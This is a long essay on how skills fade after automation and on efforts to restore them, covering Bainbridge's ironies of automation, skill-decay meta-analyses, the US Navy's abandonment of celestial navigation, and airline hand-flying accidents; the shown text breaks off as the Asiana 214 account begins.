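# Relearning manual skills after automation: celestial navigation, hand flying and the movement against smartphones

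## What automation does to skill, and what counts as taking it back

When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it mostly stop practising, and after some years many can no longer do it well. Organisations seldom try to reverse this, but some have. The US Navy teaches officers celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the measured heights of the sun, moon, planets or stars. The US Naval Academy had dropped the subject but decided in 2015 to bring it back. The method is accurate to within a mile or two in good conditions and does not work under cloud, while GPS, the American satellite positioning system, gives the Navy a ship's position to within feet. Aviation regulators have pressed airlines to give pilots more hand flying, which means controlling the aircraft directly with the autopilot off. Some schools, families and groups of young people have put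 their smartphones away.

The Navy's case is the clearest puzzle, because celestial navigation is by almost any measure worse than the method that replaced it. The usual defence is that star sights are a backup skill, kept for when the machine fails or is unavailable. Backup skills are awkward to pay for. *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, calls their upkeep a problem that has plagued system developers for decades. Soldiers must stay ready for some tasks that may not come up for real in anyone's career, and operators of automated systems may never need the manual skill at all. Whether the money is well spent depends a good deal on what automation does to the operator, and the standard account of that is more than forty years old.

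### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room. Her central claim is that automating routine work leaves the rare hard cases to human operators and removes the practice that would have prepared them for those cases.

She argues first that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable will automate every task he can specify. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and often gets little support in doing them. In practice, these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

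An operator who takes over from automation needs manual control skill. Studies that Bainbridge cites compared experienced and inexperienced operators as they moved a process from one level to another. The experienced operator made as few actions as possible and moved the output smoothly to its new value, while the beginner's output swung back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, especially the timing and size of each correction, so a veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may handle the plant like a beginner. He acts, waits to see what happens, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or his own clumsy correction. He is also asked to take over only when something has probably already gone wrong.

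Diagnosing the fault takes cognitive skill, and Bainbridge identifies two weaknesses in it. The first concerns long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they build it only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without exercises mostly doesn't stick. The second concerns the operator's understanding of what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have that time and decides on very little information.

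Navigation and flying both require motor and cognitive skills. The motor skills include bringing a star's image down to the horizon with a sextant on a moving deck, and holding an airliner level in gusts. The cognitive skills include knowing where one is, noticing that an instrument has failed and deciding what to do next. Practising one kind of skill does not guarantee the other, so a pilot can control the aircraft well and still lose track of where it is.

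Bainbridge thinks people cannot keep in touch with an automated process just by watching it. Even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that if the computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

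She proposes modest remedies. Operators might take manual control for a short period in each shift, and if managers find this laughable, they must provide simulator practice instead. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training should teach general strategies more than set responses. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

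The argument has limits, most of which Bainbridge states herself. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically and nobody needs the old skill, but an aircraft in the air doesn't have that option. Operators at a plant with frequent alarms get practice in their daily work. Bainbridge also relies on observation and other people's studies, and reports no new experiment. Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, were still using her list to look for ironies that persisted in three fields that depend heavily on technology.

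### How fast unused skills fade

Bainbridge gives no rate for the loss. The best-known estimate comes from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that pooled results from earlier studies. It included only studies that tested people after training and again after a period without practice, and it counted mental rehearsal as practice. That left 189 independent results, or 178 without the 11 outliers.

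For each result they computed an effect size, *d*, by subtracting the average score at the end of training from the average score after the gap, then dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative *d* means loss. The overall *d* was −0.95. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the gap would score below about 83 per cent of people fresh from training.

Tatel (2023) notes in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that about half of these results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2 per cent from gaps of more than a year. Tatel also repeated the analysis on research published up to 1998, but only with skills that have a substantial motor component. The table compares the two analyses, with the number of results in brackets.

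| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues: all skills, *d* | Tatel: motor skills scored for accuracy, *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | counted in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
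| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls smoothly. The loss is greater after two weeks than after two months, probably because the rows mix different tasks, and several hold only a handful of results. The loss after a year, in the bottom row, is based on three results, and Arthur and colleagues give it as −1.4 in their abstract but −1.27 in their table. They describe it as performance at less than 92 per cent of the earlier level, which appears to mistake a percentile for a share of performance. A *d* of −1.4 would put the average person below about 92 per cent of fresh trainees, a much heavier loss than their description suggests.

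A newer estimate avoids some of these problems. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 457 reports, again on skills with a motor component, and treats time as continuous. It estimates that people who do not use a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a mixture of the two. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people could occasionally perform the task during the gap, but speed showed no such benefit. This gives some support to Bainbridge's few minutes of hands-on control per shift. The pattern is less clear for workplace training in general. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, put the overall loss at only −0.38 and found no clear linear relation between the loss and the length of the gap.

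Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones in the 1998 analysis (−1.15 against −0.75), and experiments with airline pilots have since found a similar pattern. Part of the difference may come from how researchers scored the tasks. Accuracy fell about three times as far as speed (−1.00 against −0.32), and 95 of the 109 cognitive results were accuracy scores, compared with 50 of the 69 physical ones. It seems plausible that cognitive skills fade more, but the size of the gap is less certain.

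None of these numbers applies very well to a veteran. Of the 1998 results, 88 per cent came from laboratory work, and a typical subject trained to some standard and then stopped. A navigator who has taken star sights for ten years has practised far beyond that point. Earlier reviews treat such overlearning as the most important protection against skill loss, but only 30 results reported it, too few for Arthur and colleagues to test the claim properly.

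People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. The early evidence for this is very thin, since the experimenters mostly trained themselves. Tatel describes one, Swift, who practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained over 11 days. Another investigator tested how quickly he could recover his typing after 25 years without practice, and again after 50, when he was over eighty. The experimenters' first attempts after a long gap generally fell short of their old standard, but relearning took less time than learning had, a difference psychologists call savings. One explanation, in LearnLab's *Savings in re-learning*, is that the strength that remains from old practice is unusually stable, because older memories fade more slowly than newer ones.

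### Deskilling and never-skilling

Only people who once had a skill benefit from savings in relearning it. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, the decline of a skill through disuse, from never-skilling, the failure to acquire one that should have formed. In an automated workplace, never-skilling happens because the machine did the work from the start.

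Bainbridge anticipated this problem without having the later terms for it. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reported a concern that those plants were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have." A plant could therefore look safe for twenty years because its operators had skills that working there no longer developed.

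A deskilled officer may need only a refresher, while a never-skilled one needs the whole course and somebody to teach it. In an organisation with steady turnover, never-skilled people gradually replace deskilled ones. Soon after a navy stops teaching star sights, most of its officers are just rusty. Fifteen or twenty years later, those officers are senior or retired, the juniors have never used a sextant to navigate, and the navy may have to look outside for instructors. The longer a navy waits, the harder the decision is to reverse, and it probably becomes much harder when the last people who could teach the skill leave.

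### What counts as a reversal

An organised reversal is a deliberate, collective decision to restore a human ability or practice that people had handed to a machine, and to commit time or other resources to doing so. The definition excludes a crew that navigates by hand because its receiver has broken, since the crew did not choose to restore the skill. It also excludes a yachtsman who learns the sextant for pleasure, because he acts alone, and an organisation that praises traditional skills in a speech but schedules no time for them.

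Reversals come in three degrees:

- **Restored teaching** means that people learn the skill again. The Naval Academy's decision is an example, even if a graduate never takes another sight after the examination.
- **Restored practice** means that people exercise the skill regularly. An airline reaches this degree when its crews switch off the autopilot for part of an ordinary flight, month after month.
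- **Withdrawal** means that people set the machine aside for the task. A group of friends who give up smartphones for handsets that only call and text, and find their way by asking or by paper map, have withdrawn.

Bainbridge describes an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This case differs from the others because the operators set the automation aside against the organisation's wishes, so it was not an organised reversal, and they had nothing to relearn. Bainbridge takes it as a sign of how much skill matters to the person who has it, because an operator who knows he can take over has some standing, and without that the job is both very boring and very responsible.

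The night shift also helps to distinguish three meanings of "taking a skill back". Keeping a skill means practising it before it lapses, as Bainbridge's operators would with a short spell of hands-on control in each shift. This practice takes little time, but it is easy to cut because stopping has no immediate visible effect. Regaining a skill means rebuilding it after a lapse, which requires instructors, equipment and time. Taking back the decision means that a person's judgement, rather than the machine's output, settles what happens next, as it did when the night shift used skills it had never lost.

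An organisation can regain a manual skill and still leave decisions to the automated system. A navy whose officers can all work out a position from the stars may still steer by GPS every day. If an officer's star sight and the satellite receiver disagree by a mile, a sensible officer trusts the receiver, because the sight is no more accurate than that. If they disagree by thirty miles, she has good reason to suspect that something is wrong, but the ship still follows the receiver until someone with the authority to overrule it does so.

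## How the US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, 1996 to 2006

The Navy gave up celestial navigation in stages over about ten years. It first handed software the arithmetic that turns sextant readings into a position, and later dropped the sextant itself.

### One sight, from sextant to chart

At any moment the sun is directly overhead at just one point on the earth. An observer there would measure its altitude, or angle above the horizon, as 90°. The altitude falls by one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, for every nautical mile between the observer and that point. A measured altitude therefore gives the navigator's distance from the point, which places her somewhere on a circle around it. Measuring a second body gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two points where the circles cross.

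A navigator is on a ship in the North Atlantic on a late July afternoon. She estimates from the ship's course and speed since its last known position that it is near 40°N, 50°W. She points her sextant at the horizon, and a mirror on a movable arm brings an image of the sun into the same view. She moves the arm until the sun's lower edge just touches the horizon, rocking the instrument gently to make sure she is holding it upright. Hackaday explains that the rolling of the ship moves both images together, so the angle between them does not change. She notes the time to the second, because a four-second clock error shifts the calculated position about three quarters of a mile east or west at this latitude.

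The raw reading needs several corrections. The sextant may have a small error of its own, which she finds by setting it to zero and looking at the horizon. Her eye is well above the water, so the visible horizon lies slightly below the true horizontal. The air bends the sun's light and makes the sun look higher than it is. She also measured the sun's edge, while the almanac is about its centre. With plausible figures for a ship's bridge, the corrections look like this:

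| Step | Angle |
|---|---|
| Sextant reading, sun's lower edge | 57°26.3′ |
| Sextant reads slightly high | −1.0′ |
| Eye 10 metres above the sea | −5.6′ |
| Half the sun's width, less the bending of light | +15.3′ |
| Observed altitude | 57°35.0′ |

Next she opens the *Nautical Almanac*, which lists the position of the point directly under the sun for each whole hour, and uses its correction tables to allow for the extra minutes and seconds. The point's latitude, called the declination, is 20°N, and its longitude is 80°W. The ship is at about 50°W, so the sun is 30° west of the ship, roughly two hours past its highest point. This 30° is the local hour angle, or LHA.

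She can now work out what altitude she would have measured if the ship had been at exactly 40°N, 50°W. For latitude L and declination d, the computed altitude Hc follows from

sin Hc = sin L sin d + cos L cos d cos LHA

With L = 40°, d = 20° and LHA = 30°, this comes to (0.6428 × 0.3420) + (0.7660 × 0.9397 × 0.8660) = 0.8432, so Hc is about 57°29′. She also needs the sun's bearing. The angle Z between north and the sun follows from

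cos Z = (sin d − sin L sin Hc) / (cos L cos Hc)

which gives about 119°. The sun is in the west, so she counts the angle anticlockwise from north and gets a compass bearing, or azimuth, of about 241°.

Her observed altitude was 57°35′, six minutes more than the altitude computed for the assumed position. The ship must therefore be six nautical miles nearer than that position to the point directly beneath the sun. On the chart she measures these six miles, called the intercept, from the assumed position along the bearing of 241°, and draws a line of position at right angles to the bearing. The line stands in for a short piece of a circle with a radius of 1,945 miles, which is so large that a straight line will do.

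The ship could be anywhere along that line. To get a fix, the navigator needs a second line, either from a body in another direction or from the sun a few hours later, after she has moved the first line by the distance the ship has sailed. More lines help her spot an inaccurate one. Frederic Kapp, who took the star sights aboard a replica of Captain Cook's *Endeavour*, described one morning's work in *The Navigator's Newsletter* (1998), the bulletin of the volunteer-run Navigation Foundation. He took sixteen observations of four stars and turned them into a fix with a special calculator in about ten minutes.

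The same work takes much longer by hand and is easy to get wrong. In the 1990s, midshipmen at the US Naval Academy entered as many as 20 figures for each star, according to Military Times. No step is hard, but a mistake in one carries through to the result. In The Navigation Foundation's *The Navigator's Newsletter* (2005), a member named Gayle Stone admitted to always adding a correction for the moon's movement that should sometimes have been subtracted. On one practice problem the correction was 7.2 miles, so using the wrong sign put the line 14.4 miles off.

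Estimates of a good navigator's accuracy vary widely. Hackaday puts a highly experienced one within about a quarter of a nautical mile. Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on Navy ships in the 1980s, writes on a UC San Diego page that under good conditions at sea he could get within half a mile in about 30 minutes. Lt. Cmdr. Ryan Rogers of the Naval Academy told Military Times 1.5 miles, and an instructor in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* thought even a skilled navigator might be off by several. The figures probably differ mainly because they describe different people and conditions. Hutchins notes that a handheld GPS receiver costs less than a hundred dollars and gives a position within a few metres, hundreds of times a second. Even a quarter-mile error is about a hundred times larger. The difference matters a great deal near a coast but seldom in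 mid-ocean, where there is usually nothing within miles to hit.

### The case for cutting the course

By 1995 the Air Force had a working network of two dozen GPS satellites. The Naval Academy began to review its curriculum in 1996. Military Times traces the review partly to a cheating scandal in the early 1990s, after which the Academy expelled 24 midshipmen. The reviewers judged the required second-year course in celestial navigation outdated. Adm. Charles Larson, then the superintendent, consulted commanders of Navy ships, cut the course and added lessons in computer navigation. According to the Navigation Foundation, special committees in 1997 and 1998 both recommended less class time for traditional star sights and more for electronics. Captains and admirals from the operational fleet contributed to those recommendations.

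The Academy had reasonable grounds for dropping the subject. Before the decision, the magazine *Ocean Navigator* reported the view of the Academy's Board of Visitors that celestial navigation "is seldom used in the fleet". Frederick Davis, an associate dean, pointed out that the Academy no longer taught the slide rule either. He said that the curriculum was very full and that specialised schools elsewhere could teach subjects like this one. Rogers's own career tends to support Davis's view. In 2004 Rogers spent two weeks at Norfolk studying the stars before he became navigator of the cruiser *Thomas S. Gates*, but he never needed a sextant aboard.

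New officers also had more to learn. Ships were getting the Voyage Management System, which combines GPS, radar and other instruments to track a ship's position and course. Rear Adm. Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, explained in Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016) that this system was complex and that "we don't have infinite training time available." Hours spent on celestial navigation left less time for equipment that officers would use on every watch. Research on skill retention also supports the decision to cut the course, though nobody seems to have made this argument at the time. A midshipman who learned to work a sight at nineteen and never did another would have lost much of the skill within a year or two, so the course alone could not have given the Navy a dependable backup.

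Rare use is a weaker reason to stop teaching celestial navigation than it seems, because any backup is seldom used, including a lifeboat. The value of a backup depends on how likely the main system is to fail and what happens to the ship if it does, and the reasons Davis and White gave address neither. The slide rule is also a poor comparison. Someone whose calculator breaks can pick up another, but a ship's spare GPS receiver depends on the same satellites as the first, so both will fail if the signal is lost.

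### What stopped in 1998 and what stopped in 2006

Accounts of when the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation differ because they refer to different parts of the skill. According to Military Times, midshipmen studied the subject until 1998. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), an article from the Academy's public affairs office, says the Academy removed it in 2006.

In mid-May 1998 the Naval Academy announced that midshipmen would use a commercial program called The Cap'n to work out their sights, instead of pad and pencil, but would still learn the sextant, according to Ocean Navigator's *Despite buzz. Navy will still teach stars*. The *Baltimore Sun* reported that midshipmen would no longer need to master the sextant. The Associated Press, working from the *Sun*, took this to mean the end of celestial navigation at the Academy, and on 22 May the *New York Times* published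 an editorial lamenting the loss.

In a statement printed by the Navigation Foundation, the next superintendent, Vice Adm. John Ryan, said that some newspapers had overstated the change. The second-year navigation course and instruction in the principles and theory of celestial navigation would continue. Midshipmen would spend less time on the tables but would still practise with sextants during summer cruises along the East Coast.

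After 1998 a midshipman still measured the sun's height above the horizon with a sextant and noted the time, but software calculated the ship's position. The change was smaller than the newspapers made it seem. Navigators had used calculators for years, and Pepperday, writing from a marine navigation firm in Sydney, notes that the *Nautical Almanac* had printed the mathematics for them since 1989, though he thought its instructions impractical. More importantly, an officer with a sextant, an accurate clock and a working laptop could still find the ship's position if GPS failed, though no longer if the power failed too.

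The Navy made larger cuts afterwards. The Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps (NROTC), which prepares officers at civilian universities, stopped teaching the subject in 2000, according to Arneson, and Officer Candidate School did not teach it. That year the Navy also began replacing sextants and paper charts with computers. In 2006 it removed celestial navigation from its list of core competencies and from all its training, a Navy spokeswoman later told Ocean Navigator. The Academy dropped the subject the same year, apparently because of that decision.

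Military Times's account is consistent with this sequence, adding that some lessons survived 1998 and ended within years. Prizes that the Navigation Foundation used to give for navigation at the Academy may also support it. The last Dutton Award to a midshipman listed in Starpath's *Index For All Issues Instructions*, a guide to the Foundation's newsletters, was in the summer of 2006. That could be a coincidence, because the Foundation was short of volunteers by then.

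The Academy seems to have stopped teaching hand calculation in 1998 and the sextant by about 2006. It may have continued to teach a little theory. The Academy's 2010 curriculum manual did not mention celestial navigation, but in 2013 a spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that officer candidates still got a theoretical overview, though nobody taught them to use a sextant. That overview would not have enabled a new officer to fix a ship's position by celestial navigation.

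### The protests

People protested in 1998, when the Academy had dropped only the pencil-and-paper work. The editor of *Proceedings*, a naval magazine, received more than a dozen letters. Other people wrote to ask whether they could have the Academy's $1,500 sextants for a museum, a mantelpiece or a yacht, but the Academy kept them. The midshipmen were relieved by the change. Military Times describes the 1998 dispute in detail but mentions no protest in 2006, when the Navy dropped the subject altogether. If there was none, perhaps the people who cared most believed they had already lost.

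Much of the protest was about tradition, but some of it was a serious argument for keeping a backup. Burton's newspaper column *What's a Sailor Without Stars?* (June 1998) made both arguments. Burton, who had served in the Navy during the Second World War, thought it downright stupid for the service to rely on computers and satellites alone. He kept an old manual typewriter for the days when his Mac went blank, and thought the Navy should keep sextants for the same reason. He answered the objection that clouds hide the stars by saying that the weather would probably clear before anyone could repair or replace a satellite.

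Burton's evidence was weak. He took as a warning the failure of a commercial satellite in May, at about the time of the Academy's announcement, which cut off about 90 per cent of the country's pagers. But the satellite was unrelated to GPS, which is a network of many satellites and, according to the American government, has never been shut off. He also wrote as though the sextant were about to be abandoned, which was not the case in 1998.

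His better point was that the system could fail in the middle of a war, long after the sailors who had learned to navigate by the stars had retired. Officers who had never learned the skill did eventually replace those who were merely rusty. Rogers told Military Times in 2015 that the Navy had gone about ten years without teaching the subject, and that its new lieutenants "don't have that instruction."

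Experienced navigators disagreed about the Academy's actual change in 1998, from tables to software. Roger Jones, a director of the Navigation Foundation, told a beginner that a calculator lets people make errors without knowing it, while a written form lets them go back and find the mistake. Kapp found errors harder to catch with the tables, because he did not discover them until the end of the computation, whereas a wrong answer on the calculator was obvious and he could just enter the figures again. He still wanted students to start with the tables, because "gadgets can get wet, run out of power or break". The Academy could have met both men's concerns by teaching the hand method once and using software after that. Ryan's promise to reduce the time spent on tables, without abolishing it, suggests that this was roughly the plan.

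### Who kept the skill

Civilian ships' officers kept learning celestial navigation after the Navy stopped teaching it. The US Merchant Marine Academy at Kings Point, New York, which trains officers for commercial ships, never dropped the subject. In 2013 its students spent five hours a week on it in the classroom and laboratory, from the definition of time through sextant sights to plotting lines of position. The state maritime academies in Maine and Massachusetts taught it too. Shashi Kumar, the academic dean at Kings Point, told Ocean Navigator that he could not imagine calling himself a mariner if he were completely ignorant of celestial navigation.

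Pride of that sort may have helped, but the maritime academies also had a firmer reason to keep teaching celestial navigation. To qualify as third mates, their students must pass a Coast Guard examination that emphasizes it heavily. The Naval Academy's students faced no such outside examination. The Navy set its own requirements, and when it changed them, the academy changed its teaching.

Coast Guard officers do not need the licence, and with no examination to prepare them for, the service's academy cut back the subject much as the Navy did. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it merged separate courses in coastal and celestial navigation into a single semester, and then dropped celestial navigation from 2005 to 2008. The Coast Guard was still testing merchant officers on the subject during those years.

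Merchant officers also used the sky in routine work. Capt. Peg Brandon of Maine Maritime Academy said that the sun's bearing is still a convenient way to check a ship's compasses for errors far offshore. She nonetheless expected celestial navigation to get steadily less emphasis in a crowded curriculum, as it had at Annapolis. Kings Point kept its course and its instructors, one of whom, Capt. Timothy Tisch, shared his materials when the Naval Academy later decided to rebuild a programme.

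The Navigation Foundation tried to keep celestial navigation alive without examinations or paid staff. Experienced navigators started it in 1981, while GPS was still being built. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain and one of the founders, expected that in a national emergency the United States would have to shut GPS down because an enemy could use it too. Training many people in celestial navigation at short notice would be hard, so he wanted the Foundation to keep in touch with everyone who had taught it, in effect as a reserve of instructors.

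The volunteer instructors, most of them veterans of the Second World War and Korea, grew old. By the autumn of 2005, Carraway and Jones were the only original directors left, and Carraway wrote that it was very difficult to find experienced people willing to volunteer. Ten years later, at 88, he told Military Times that the old celestial navigators had all died.

The Navigation Foundation's own records show that it was still active after 2002, the year in which Military Times and the Los Angeles Times (2015), which carried the same report, say it disbanded. In 2005 it claimed some 500 active members and had just found a new editor, David Burch, who put all 88 back issues of its newsletter, more than 1,100 pages, into electronic form. It was still publishing in the spring of 2008. A notice on its website says that it discontinued its non-profit corporate structure in January 2009 and that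 its members stayed in contact. Two years later the Navy began training ships' navigators in celestial navigation again.

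## The airline accidents that put hand flying on the regulators' agenda, 1996 to 2013

Airline pilots practised hand flying less in their everyday work as airlines bought more capable aircraft and pilots used the equipment that came with them. Nobody really decided that this should happen, and no airline dropped hand flying in the way the Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation. Pilots still had to fly by hand to earn a licence and pass their regular checks.

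Three automated systems do most of the flying. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a height, a heading or a path. The autothrottle sets the engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. The flight management computer stores the route, calculates heights and speeds along it, and sends them to the other two systems. The autopilot and autothrottle each have several modes, which determine what they control, and the crew must know which mode is active. On a typical flight the pilots take off by hand, switch the autopilot on within minutes, and switch it off again shortly before landing. A ten-hour flight may therefore include only a few minutes of hand flying, and long-haul pilots get the least practice because they make the fewest flights.

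### Two early warnings

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its crew and autopilot had worked against each other. The crash killed 264 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a team with members from NASA and the European authorities to study how crews dealt with cockpit automation. The team published its conclusions in the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

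The team was mainly concerned that pilots did not understand what the automation was doing. Crews said they often asked "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The team also thought that manual skills were degrading among pilots who used automation frequently or flew long-haul, some of whom made only two or three landings a month. Many airlines did not require practice in recovering from most unusual attitudes, such as a steep bank or a nose pitched very high, and fewer pilots than before had learned this in the military.

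Some of the team's concerns now look prescient. It described high-altitude upsets in which the autopilot had disconnected and left pilots with an out-of-trim aircraft in conditions they had little experience of. It worried that crews might not notice an aircraft getting too low and slow under automatic control. It also wanted pilots to practise full stalls, in simulators that behaved like the real aircraft.

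An American Airlines aircraft crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, a month after another had clipped treetops on the approach to Bradley airport in Connecticut. According to Air Facts' *Stepping down in automation* (2020), the airline asked Warren Vanderburgh, a captain who had spent 27 years in the Air Force, to deal with accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from dependence on automation. In April 1997 he gave a class called "Children of the Magenta Line" at the airline's training academy in Dallas. The name refers to the magenta line that marks the programmed route on the cockpit display. Deener, an editor at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, credits Vanderburgh with coining the phrase for pilots who had grown used to following that line.

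Vanderburgh wanted pilots to choose the right amount of automation, and to step down a level when the computer was not doing what they needed. A pilot given a sudden change of runway might stop typing into the flight management computer and set a heading on the autopilot directly, or fly the aircraft by hand. Pilots still share a video of the class, but it was one airline's training session, and no regulator had to act on it.

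### Colgan Air 3407, February 2009

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. The aircraft had no autothrottle, so the captain set the power by hand. The following account comes from *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents independently of the FAA.

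The captain cut the power almost to idle to slow down, and the first officer lowered the landing gear. The speed fell from roughly 180 knots to 131 in about twenty seconds. A low-speed marker was rising on both pilots' airspeed displays for the last 18 seconds, but neither pilot responded. Then the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off, and the autopilot disconnected as designed.

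A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, so that the air no longer flows smoothly over it and lift falls. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down and adding power. When the shaker went off, the aircraft had not yet stalled and had enough speed to recover, but within a second the captain pulled back. He added power, though less than the procedure required. The wing stalled, and a second device, the stick pusher, pushed the column forward three times to lower the nose. Each time, the captain pulled against it. The first officer retracted the flaps without an order from him, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit a house 27 seconds after the first warning, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

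The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's response to the stick shaker. It listed four contributing factors: the crew's failure to monitor the speed, their unrelated conversation during the descent, the captain's poor management of the flight, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. According to FlightGlobal, Tom Haueter, who headed the board's aviation safety office, said he had never seen a pilot react to a stall that way.

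The captain's record suggests that he had never learned to fly well, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The NTSB found that he had not built a good foundation in instrument flying early in his career, and that nobody had properly dealt with his continuing weaknesses. He had failed a series of tests and relied heavily on the autopilot to keep the aircraft steady. The autopilot may still have hidden the problem from his employers and perhaps from him.

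A month later, on 10 March, another Colgan crew made the same initial mistake while approaching Burlington, Vermont, in the same type of aircraft. Both crews had left a switch in its icing position, which raises the speed at which the stall warning operates, while preparing to land at the lower speeds used without ice. Neither crew anticipated the warning. At Burlington the captain pushed the control column forward and added full power, the warning stopped within five seconds, and the aircraft landed normally. She had been flying by hand, which did not keep her from getting slow but may have helped her respond, since her hands were already on the controls. However, she also had an examiner sitting behind her and 800 to 1,000 hours in the Q400, which the Buffalo captain had qualified to fly less than three months before his accident.

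The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but that it could not determine how much. The captain had been sleeping in the crew room at Newark and had logged into a company computer at 3:10 that morning. The first officer had travelled overnight from the Seattle area. But the NTSB noted that rested pilots make the same errors, and that the two had done other things well during the flight.

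The training was also poorly designed for what happened. Both pilots had practised stall recoveries at Colgan without recorded difficulty. But they knew the exercises were coming, the autopilot did not disconnect, and they recovered at the first warning without entering a full stall. The FAA's team had asked for full-stall training thirteen years earlier. The airspeed display lacked an amber band above the danger zone, and the crew had no audible warning before the stick shaker activated.

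The display, the switch and the conversation explain fairly well why the warning went off, but not why the captain pulled back. The board attributed that to startle and confusion, which is compatible with weak skill, since it also thought the correct response should have been automatic. Poor handling did more damage in this accident than in the other two, but the accident is weak evidence that automation had eroded a skill the captain once had.

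### Air France 447, June 2009

Less than four months later, on 1 June, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to two copilots. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall.

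One copilot took over and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The probes recovered within about a minute, but the crew did not understand what was happening, and neither did the captain when he returned. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the aircraft went from cruise to the ocean in less than four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died.

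The *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, the French investigation bureau, described the Air France 447 accident as a chain of events. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the first two, the inconsistent airspeeds and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". According to the BEA, the crew then failed to connect the loss of airspeed with the procedure for it and were slow to see that the aircraft had left its path. They next failed to recognise the approaching stall, and finally the stall itself.

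The pilots flew badly by hand, but nobody had trained them for the situation they were in. The summary in AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* cites a lack of training in hand flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. In the thin air at that height, an aircraft responds more sharply to the controls and has a smaller margin above a stall. Everyday flying would not have given the pilots this practice, even if they had hand-flown every landing, because airliners in cruise fly close above and below one another and crews normally leave height-keeping to the autopilot.

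Much of the failure was also cognitive. The aircraft was flying level before the readings failed, and roughly the same nose angle and engine power would have kept it level. Maintaining them takes some delicacy on the controls, but mostly it requires knowing what has gone wrong. These pilots were more like Bainbridge's operator who must take over in a hurry than her veteran who has lost the timing needed for manual control.

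The equipment made the diagnosis harder. The stall warning sounded for long stretches, but it stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computer rejected the data. When the pilot correctly eased the nose down, the measured speed rose enough to restart the warning. The cockpit had no display of the wing's angle to the air, and at times the guidance bars on the screens indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. Airbus and Air France knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the probes, but not yet on this aircraft. AVweb notes that the European regulator had recognised how severe such events were but decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

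Other crews had lost their airspeed readings to ice in the same family of aircraft and had kept control. That counts against blaming the design alone, and against the idea that automation had left airline pilots in general unable to cope.

### Asiana 214, July 2013

The third accident happened in daylight and good weather on 6 July 2013, as an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down the correct slope there was out of service. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but new to the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

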